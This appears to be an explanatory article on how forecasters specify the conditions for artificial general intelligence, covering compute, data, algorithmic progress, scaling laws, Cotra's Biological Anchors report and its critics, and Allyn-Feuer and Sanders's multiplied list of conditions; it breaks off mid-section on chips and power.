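# The conditions for artificial general intelligence and how forecasters have specified them

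## What it means for AGI to have conditions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when it will arrive, but they set different thresholds for it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organization RAND, requires AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

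Wherever the line for AGI is drawn, a date for crossing it depends on conditions: things that must happen, or keep happening, before AGI exists. The four that forecasters cite most often are computing power, training data, new algorithmic ideas and, on some definitions, wide use across the economy. Money is another condition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks the inputs to AI. Political permission is also a condition. Genewein and colleagues count deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks to progress beyond AGI. Accidents, misuse or public backlash might lead governments to cap what developers may build, although rivalry between states makes such caps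 less likely. Governments could also impose caps before AGI is reached.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system, which researchers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The word also covers the equipment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines compute as specialized chips plus the data centers and electricity that run them.

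During training, a model processes a huge number of examples, mostly text split into word fragments called tokens, while a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model each time someone gives it a question or a task. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between serving customers, building stronger models and studying safety, so any one training run can use only some of the world's chips. The cost of inference can itself be a condition for AGI. If a definition requires machines to be cheaper than workers, a system that costs more to run than a worker's salary does not meet it, however capable it is.

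Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 150 times as much, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review published by the UK government. The report estimates that training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year and that training datasets grow about 2.5-fold.

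Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find a better model design, training recipe or way of choosing data. According to the same review, it improves by a factor of two to six each year. A result that required 100 units of compute one year would then require between 17 and 50 the next.

### Scaling laws

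Forecasters can work with these quantities because performance has followed them in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and plotted the results. All their main models were Transformers, the design behind most language models today. The errors fell along a smooth curve:

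L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. C is the training compute, assuming a model of the best size and enough text. C₀ is a fitted constant that depends on the text and how the researchers split it into tokens. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and Kaplan and colleagues measured it at about 0.050.

Because the exponent is only 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11% (10^(−0.05) is about 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The law became influential anyway because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it holds over many orders of magnitude, so developers can train cheap models to estimate how a very expensive one will perform.

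In practice those estimates have been shaky. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a minimum value for the loss and treats the law as a fit to the range researchers have tested, with no guarantee that it holds beyond that range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable.

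An early correction to advice on how to use training compute meant that forecasters had to count the supply of text, as well as the supply of chips, among the conditions for AGI. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, many of them larger than Kaplan's, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which did better on a wide range of tasks than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, using the same compute but a quarter of the model size and more than four times as much text. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would need about three times as much text under the older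 advice and ten times as much under the newer.

The formula also predicts only loss, and nobody has established what loss a model with human-level abilities would have. Particular skills can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Anyone who derives an AGI date from a scaling law must therefore assume which level of loss corresponds to AGI.

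### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

A condition is necessary if AGI would not arrive without it, and sufficient if it would bring about AGI by itself. A condition is merely helpful if AGI could arrive without it but would arrive sooner with it.

Large amounts of compute are necessary for AGI on almost every account. Forecasters disagree about whether compute and data would also be sufficient, given today's methods and some incremental improvement, and Sarma and colleagues consider this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Those who think they would be sufficient point to how long the scaling laws have held and how many abilities have come with scale. Their opponents think current designs lack something, such as causal reasoning, that more compute and data will not supply. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that today's methods need additions, including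 the ability to keep learning after training. If that is right, AGI could come no earlier than the year in which enough compute becomes available, and would probably come later.

A claim that a condition is necessary for AGI is incomplete without a date, because a condition that is only helpful in the long run may be necessary to meet a deadline. AI tools that speed up AI research are a plausible example, since human researchers might reach AGI without them, only more slowly. If researchers would reach AGI in 2045 without the tools, then the tools are helpful for reaching AGI at some point but necessary for reaching it by 2035.

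### Three ways to combine conditions

Some forecasters list conditions that must all be met for AGI and multiply their probabilities. Five conditions at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%. This method is sound only if the forecaster estimates each probability assuming the earlier conditions have been met. Conditions for AGI tend to be met or missed together, since a boom in AI revenue would pay for chips, power plants and researchers all at once, so a forecaster who estimates each probability independently will underestimate the chance of AGI. The product is also too low if developers could reach AGI without meeting one of the conditions.

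Other forecasters set a single threshold. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has four parts that a user can adjust: investment in training, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress, and the amount of compute required for transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first three determine how much compute developers can use in a given year, adjusted for better algorithms. The model compares that amount with the requirement and gives a probability for each year. These probabilities depend mostly on where the threshold lies. The model also treats crossing the threshold as sufficient, because none of its four parts represents a missing idea or a government prohibition.

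The adjustment for better algorithms relies on a further way of combining conditions, in which inputs replace one another. Researchers express it as a product:

effective compute = compute × efficiency gain

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the efficiency gain as how many times more training compute the old algorithm would have needed to match the new one. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's algorithms and that a developer has only enough chips for 10²⁸. An algorithm ten times as efficient would make up the shortfall. Tom Davidson used this measure in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate the gap between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

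Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. Each year, better hardware multiplies compute per dollar by about 1.5, spending on compute grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. If AGI required a thousand times more effective compute, reaching it would take just under three years at the unrounded rate, about four and a half if spending stopped growing, and a little over five if algorithms stopped improving. Either change would therefore delay AGI by about two years, whereas it would rule AGI out if growth in spending and progress in algorithms were treated as necessary conditions.

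The result depends on the growth rates, and the one for algorithms is very uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure twenty times that of Genewein and colleagues. It measures how fast the compute needed falls for a level of capability that has already been achieved, and new levels may not come within reach at the same rate. If they did, the thousandfold gap would close in about fifteen months.

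There is also evidence that chips and algorithms are imperfect substitutes. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. At small scale, these improvements and others from the literature explained a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. The experiments used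 models of at most 29 million parameters, so the larger figures depend on extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a freeze in spending would also slow the gains from algorithms, and the delay would be longer than the two years in the example.

The product that defines effective compute has no term for data. Developers can use compute to produce some data by having models generate text or practice in simulations, but Genewein and colleagues note that naive repeated training on a model's own output can make the model worse.

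### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasts can also differ because they are about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first begins when some system first has a capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second, deployment, begins when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. Language models drafted most of the study's prose, which RAND's researchers directed and checked. The framework is useful, but readers do better to take figures from the surveys and experiments the study cites.

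Its example is a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on the labor market until 2045. Both can be right, because the computer scientist is dating the first stage and the economist the last. An economist who expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity did in factories could name a date decades after 2030 without disagreeing with the computer scientist. In surveys, AI researchers also give very different dates for high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers) and full automation of labor (every occupation can be fully automated).

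Each later stage has conditions that the earlier one lacks. Deploying a system in hospitals requires a regulator's approval and changes in how hospitals organize their work, but a laboratory can build the system without either. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable systems might shorten the delay between development and deployment by helping with their own introduction, so forecasters also have to assume how long that delay will be.

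### What makes a condition explicit

An explicit condition for AGI has a threshold, a way of measuring it, a date, and a stated assumption about the rest of the world. "AGI needs better algorithms" has none of these, so no event could show whether it has been met.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a projection with all four. It projects that by 2030, AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several days. It measures task length by the time a human professional would need, counting tasks that the systems finish 80% of the time, and assumes that this length will keep doubling about every seven months. If systems reach the threshold early, that would show the doubling assumption was wrong, and Sarma and colleagues already saw signs of a faster pace in the data.

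Sarma and colleagues propose that once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, planners should revise any scenario in which AGI is far off. This condition has a threshold but no date, and it is hard to measure reliably because there is no standard way to calculate the share and AI companies keep the most informative records private. The study largely assumes that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, though at varying rates. It says that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could end them.

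## The Biological Anchors report and the compute needed to match the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around one explicit condition, that some project can afford enough compute to train a transformative model. She defined this as a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. She shared the draft in a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that the numbers were still very much in flux. Readers came to call the report Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors, because she based her compute estimates on the amount of computation that brains and evolution have used.

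### Estimates of the brain's speed

Earlier forecasters had also used estimates of the brain's computing speed to predict when AI would match people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that this would happen around 2010, when supercomputers would reach the brain's speed, about 10¹³ operations per second. He estimated that the retina takes 10⁹ operations per second to detect edges and motion, and scaled that up to the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Both accepted that a machine would also need the right software, but they based their dates on hardware.

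In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) revisited the brain estimate for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method counts signals between cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought would probably cover learning too.

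Scaling up Moravec's retina figure to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, but Carlsmith treated this range as weak evidence because those networks may use far more compute than the task needs. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

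These are estimates of how much compute would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this number of bricks is enough but not whether fewer would also work. Computer speed was no longer the obstacle, since the Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020. Nobody had the software to run on it, however. Machine learning developers produce software through training, so Cotra set out to estimate how much compute the training would take.

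### Six ways to count the training compute

Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of training produces general intelligence, and looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the six she used, with the FLOP each implies for someone using the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
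|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network as fast as the brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
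| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's central estimate is ten thousand times higher, because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones and because a low figure would have implied a good chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had already used enough compute to be transformative.

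To estimate the computation performed by evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The resulting estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

Most of the weight, 65%, is on the three neural network anchors. They rest on a product:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second (three or four words when reading). H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. D is the number of data points. Cotra set F close to the brain's speed, gave the model as many parameters as a network of that speed would usually have, and estimated D using the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.

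Cotra's median for D was 22 trillion, according to a reader's comment on her 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Suppose F is 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's best guess. Training then takes about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if judging each data point takes one second, and 2 × 10³⁵ if it takes a million seconds, or about twelve days. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research project might get none for weeks. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

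The formula also magnifies errors in the brain estimate. A faster brain implies a larger model, and Cotra assumed that the data needed to train a model grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. If the brain is ten times faster than Carlsmith estimated, training takes about 63 times as much compute (10 × 10^0.8).

The genome anchor replaces the network's parameter count with the much smaller number of bytes in human DNA. It assumes a training process like evolution, which takes years to get feedback on a set of genes, so each data point requires a great deal of compute. Cotra gave it little weight, partly because the machine learning models of the time looked nothing like a genome.

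### From FLOP to a year

To estimate when a requirement would be met, Cotra projected how much compute the largest project could buy. She assumed the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

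According to Epoch AI, the report put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. According to Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, she also ran a conservative version which assumed that compute prices would halve every 3.5 years and that hardware would improve by a factor of only ten thousand in total, and it still gave a 50% chance by 2100.

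Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. At her rates, it would buy four times as much in 2025, and better algorithms would make each FLOP four times as effective. By this simplified calculation, a billion-dollar project in 2025 would have the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor, near the middle of Cotra's distribution, requires about 19 million times as much.

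Falling prices multiply affordable compute by 1.32 a year, rising spending by 1.41 and better algorithms by 1.32, for a combined factor of 2.46. Closing the gap takes ln(19 million) / ln(2.46), or just under 19 years, so the project succeeds around 2044. If algorithms instead became three times as efficient each year from 2025 on, with the other rates unchanged, the combined factor would be 5.6 and the date would be around 2035. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year for algorithmic gains. The low end would put the date at 2038 and the high end at 2032. This calculation leaves out Cotra's caps on spending and algorithmic gains. The spending cap would delay the slow case slightly, and the algorithmic cap would reduce the benefit of fast progress.

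At Cotra's rates, each tenfold increase in the compute requirement delays the forecast date by about two and a half years, so the long-horizon anchor gives a date about 13 years later than the short-horizon one.

### What has to be true besides the compute

Cotra's model estimates the probability that the required compute will be affordable, which she clearly distinguished from the probability of transformative AI. A forecaster has to make several further assumptions to treat the first as an estimate of the second.

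The Biological Anchors report assumes that somebody will find a training method that works once there is enough compute for it. The anchors give the size of a training run but don't specify the architecture, the objective or the tasks. Cotra reserves 10% probability for the case in which all six estimates are too low, but this does not cover a delay between when a project can afford the compute and when someone works out how to use it.

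Data is another constraint. The reader who cited the median of 22 trillion data points compared it with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. Audio, video and human feedback could make up some of the difference, but long-horizon training would also need tasks that take weeks or years to judge, which internet text does not supply. A comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that the framework can handle a shortage of data by raising the compute requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. That is true, but the forecaster then needs an estimate of how fast data collection improves, which Cotra did not provide.

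Training environments raise a similar problem, especially for the evolution anchor. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Cotra counted the computation in animals' neurons but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Cotra thought the model's own computation would probably make up most of the total, but said this was less clear for evolution. If she was wrong, the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher, and 10⁴¹ would not be the safe upper bound that some readers take it to be.

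Cotra's model also leaves out whether anyone would deploy a transformative model. A transformative model is defined by what many running copies would do, but Cotra's model estimates only when such a model could be trained. Running the copies would be relatively easy. In the 2044 case above, better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon training requirement to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Chips that could perform that much in a year could afterwards run more than a hundred million copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each.

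Cotra did not model events that might halt AI research, such as regulation. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* accepted this as long as the forecast was presented as conditional, but noted that if regulation delayed progress by 20 years, the forecast would have omitted one of the most important factors.

In passages that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes, Cotra expected the omissions to make the model overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term and understate it by the 2070s. In the near term, she thought, data, testing or regulatory compliance might hold up a project even if it could pay for the compute. By the 2070s, researchers would probably have found an entirely different path.

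### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra moved her own median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important reason was that she lowered the threshold. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of machine learning research, because faster AI research would soon produce AI that could do the rest. The lower threshold also made short horizons more plausible, since a model's code can be tested quickly. She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain, with feedback after about one second.

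She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated. In the simplified calculation, that correction makes the forecast only about two and a half years earlier.

One revision moved Cotra's forecast later. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that training data should grow in proportion to model size, faster than she had assumed. Because she had fixed the model's size based on the brain, more data per parameter meant more compute. Readers found this odd, because discovering a better way to train models should not make AGI harder to reach when developers can still use the old way. The new scaling law raises the compute needed to train a model of a given size, but lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. One commenter argued that forecasters should not hold size fixed. An animal cannot easily double its lifespan to get more data,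 so brains may have evolved to be larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get.

### Inputs against outcomes

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters systematically compare the predictions of compute-based models with what happens. The blogger Scott Alexander did this for Bio Anchors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's approach to include the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Crox took the figures for what actually happened from Epoch AI.

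Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, which Alexander considers impressive given how much data centers have grown. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold a year and which turned out to be about threefold. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

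Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. This adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it explains only part of the error. Without it, progress would be 1.7-fold a year, which would move the simplified calculation from 2044 to 2040, about halfway to the date with threefold gains. The rest of the error came from the benchmark. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

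When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. This supports Bio Anchors less than it may appear to, because he changed several inputs at once and Davidson's model includes a feedback from AI research that Cotra's lacks. Cotra's own anchors allow a direct check. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years would bring the largest runs of 2026 to the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is already past the lifetime anchor. If growth continued at this rate, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon anchor around 2029, the medium one around 2031 and the long one around 2034. The choice between horizons, Cotra's largest uncertainty, would then change the date by five years instead of 13.

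Alexander goes further and treats the short horizon as ruled out, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". Researchers now use "time horizon" for the length of tasks a finished model can complete. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs for one piece of feedback in training, and a model trained mostly on quick feedback may still complete long tasks.

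Alexander also reports a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, who had predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra. Hobbhahn objected that she used single values instead of ranges for core variables, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. Her estimate of the compute required spanned more than a dozen orders of magnitude, but the error was in a growth rate for which she had used a single value.

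### Does the brain constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that the compute needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it, so a forecaster would have to know how fast that knowledge grows and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, biology can't supply either, because it provides only one data point, about a process quite unlike engineering. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He thought they also used computation too differently for the comparison to help.

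He added that researchers look for the method that takes the fewest resources. In his view, if AGI came as late as 2040, they would have reached it by a method unknown in 2021, and estimates of the parameters and data points needed for a giant neural network would not apply to it. He also noted that forecasters have long tended to place AGI about 30 years ahead, as Cotra did.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. He argued that if a project can afford to build AGI by brute force in a given year, somebody will probably have built it by then, by that or a cheaper method. New methods could only bring the date forward. Cotra had made this argument in the report, although she treated her median as a central estimate after allowing for obstacles that might cause delay.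 Karnofsky also thought the match to the 30-year pattern was loose, and he considered Moravec's forecast a good one for 1988, when most people expected nothing similar.

The bound holds only if brute force would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would stop improving not far beyond the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky considered it "tentative and probably true" that something close to existing designs, with decades of further innovation, could lead to transformative AI.

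Events have supported Cotra and Karnofsky on this point. Astral Codex Ten finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The largest change of method, giving models more compute to reason with when they answer, built on existing designs. But Yudkowsky was right that the report's forecast was too late. He had expected AGI before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it.

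Yudkowsky's criticism of how Cotra treated algorithms has also held up well. If the required compute halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of 64 over 15 years. Someone using the methods of 2006 with 64 times the compute should then have been able to match the AI of 2021, which he found absurd. Gundlach and colleagues support him with their finding that the advantage of newer designs grows with scale, since no single multiplier can then express how much more compute the old methods would need.

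The faster effective compute grows, the less the forecast date of AGI depends on estimates of the brain's compute, and the more it depends on whether that growth can continue. Carlsmith's main range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, covers four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in Cotra's formula for training compute. Effective compute would take about 18 years to grow by that much at the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, and about seven years at the rate Crox reported.

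## Ten conditions multiplied together by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

Cotra's model made one condition explicit, that somebody can afford the compute, and left out most of the others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to list them all in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They gave each of ten conditions a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

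### The target

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and assume it must be in large-scale use by 2043. They set "roughly human cost" at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the model, a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the job needs one.

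The price limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less, but the scope is strict. A system as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it cost $1,000 an hour, even if it wrote bestsellers and advised governments. Neither would robots that could do most manual jobs but cost more than low-wage workers. The threshold is therefore higher than the one for transformative AI, which would not have to take over nearly all work.

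### Multiplying the list

The calculation rests on the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose cheap chips and cheap robots each have a 50% chance, but cheap robots have an 80% chance if chips are cheap. The chance of both is then 40%, whereas multiplying the two original figures would give 25%.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability given the conditions above | Running product |
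|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Inference costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause a decisive delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a decisive delay | 90% | 0.67% |
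| War does not cause a decisive delay | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not cause a decisive delay | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not cause a decisive delay | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the five technical conditions, from algorithms to chips and power, multiply to 1.1%. The chance of avoiding a decisive delay from any of the five possible interruptions is 38%, so the total would be 38% even if all the technical conditions were certain. If each technical condition had a probability of 80%, their product would be 33% and the total would be about 12%, near the bottom of the judges' range. Making the inference cost condition certain would raise the total from 0.4% to 2.5%, the largest increase from any single condition.

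### Algorithms, learning and robots

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged the probability for algorithms to be 60%, based on how AI had fared at tasks that looked easier than AGI. After more than a decade of work, researchers could not make a simulated nematode worm crawl or eat, although they had mapped all 302 of the real worm's neurons. Carmakers and technology companies had repeatedly announced driverless cars that did not arrive on time. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiologists were in short supply in 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that something fundamental was missing. They chose 60% rather than a lower figure because progress had been fast and researchers had 20 years left.

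The learning condition requires AI to learn faster than people do. People learn skilled work over 20 to 30 years by acting, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef that adjusts its technique after each soufflé cannot bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. If researchers built a system in the late 2030s that learned at a human pace, it would not finish learning until well after 2043. Developers would have to shorten the process with realistic simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and pool their experience. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought developers were less likely than not to manage this.

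Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed about $10 of the $25 an hour for the robot's body. A robot that lasts 20,000 hours could then cost $200,000, which they thought was about what Boston Dynamics would have to charge for Atlas, its humanoid robot. Building enough robots is harder, because manufacturers would have to make 40 million a year to supply 800 billion hours of physical work annually.

### Why inference cost gets 16%

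Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. About three of the extra orders of magnitude come from a study in which researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behavior of one cortical neuron. Another two come from counting the computation a neuron performs up to 100 times a second to determine whether to fire, as well as the signals it sends.

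The H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second and might have rented for $2.50 an hour in very large orders. At that price, a brain's worth of computation would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times the target. Training and a robot would have added to that cost.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better hardware to close less than half of this gap. Compute per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year. They set aside the last five years before 2043 for manufacturing, which left 15 years of improvement, or a factor of 38. Gains from packing transistors more densely were shrinking, and they put the chance that a replacement for the silicon transistor would arrive in time at less than 1%. Electricity was also an obstacle, because running 10²¹ FLOP per second on H100s would use about $100,000 of power an hour.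 They were almost certain that if cheap AGI did arrive by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than a brain.

How much less, they did not claim to know. They spread the probability evenly over ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOP per second or less up to 10²⁵ or more, with 10% on each. For hardware they put 50% on a tenfold improvement in compute per dollar, 40% on a hundredfold one, 8% on more than that and 2% on none. Combining the two gives a grid of 50 cases, each with its own cost:

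cost per hour = FLOP per second required / FLOP per second that $1 an hour buys

In 2023, $1 an hour bought 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A system that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would cost $2.50 an hour on chips that provide a hundred times more compute per dollar. That case passes and has a probability of 10% × 40%, or 4%. If chips improve only tenfold, the same system would cost $25 an hour, which fails because it leaves no money for training or a robot. The probabilities of the cases that pass add up to 16%.

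The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. If the ten levels are centered five orders of magnitude lower, near Carlsmith's estimate, the same grid gives about 66%. By his estimate, a single H100 could already have matched the brain's computation for $2.50 an hour.

One critic tested the higher estimate against driverless cars. If driving uses 1% of the brain, it should take 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but the cars then on the road ran on about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument but replied that the cars needed far more practice than a person and coped badly with unfamiliar places, so they were not yet doing what a human driver's brain does. He said he could be persuaded to lower the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

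### Why chips and power get 46%

The next condition is about quantity. Doing a tenth of the world's work would take about a trillion hours of AI labor a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined a chip of the late 2030s with a hundred times the H100's performance and worked out how many silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, it would take to supply that labor. The answers were so far apart that they again used equally likely scenarios, this time seven:

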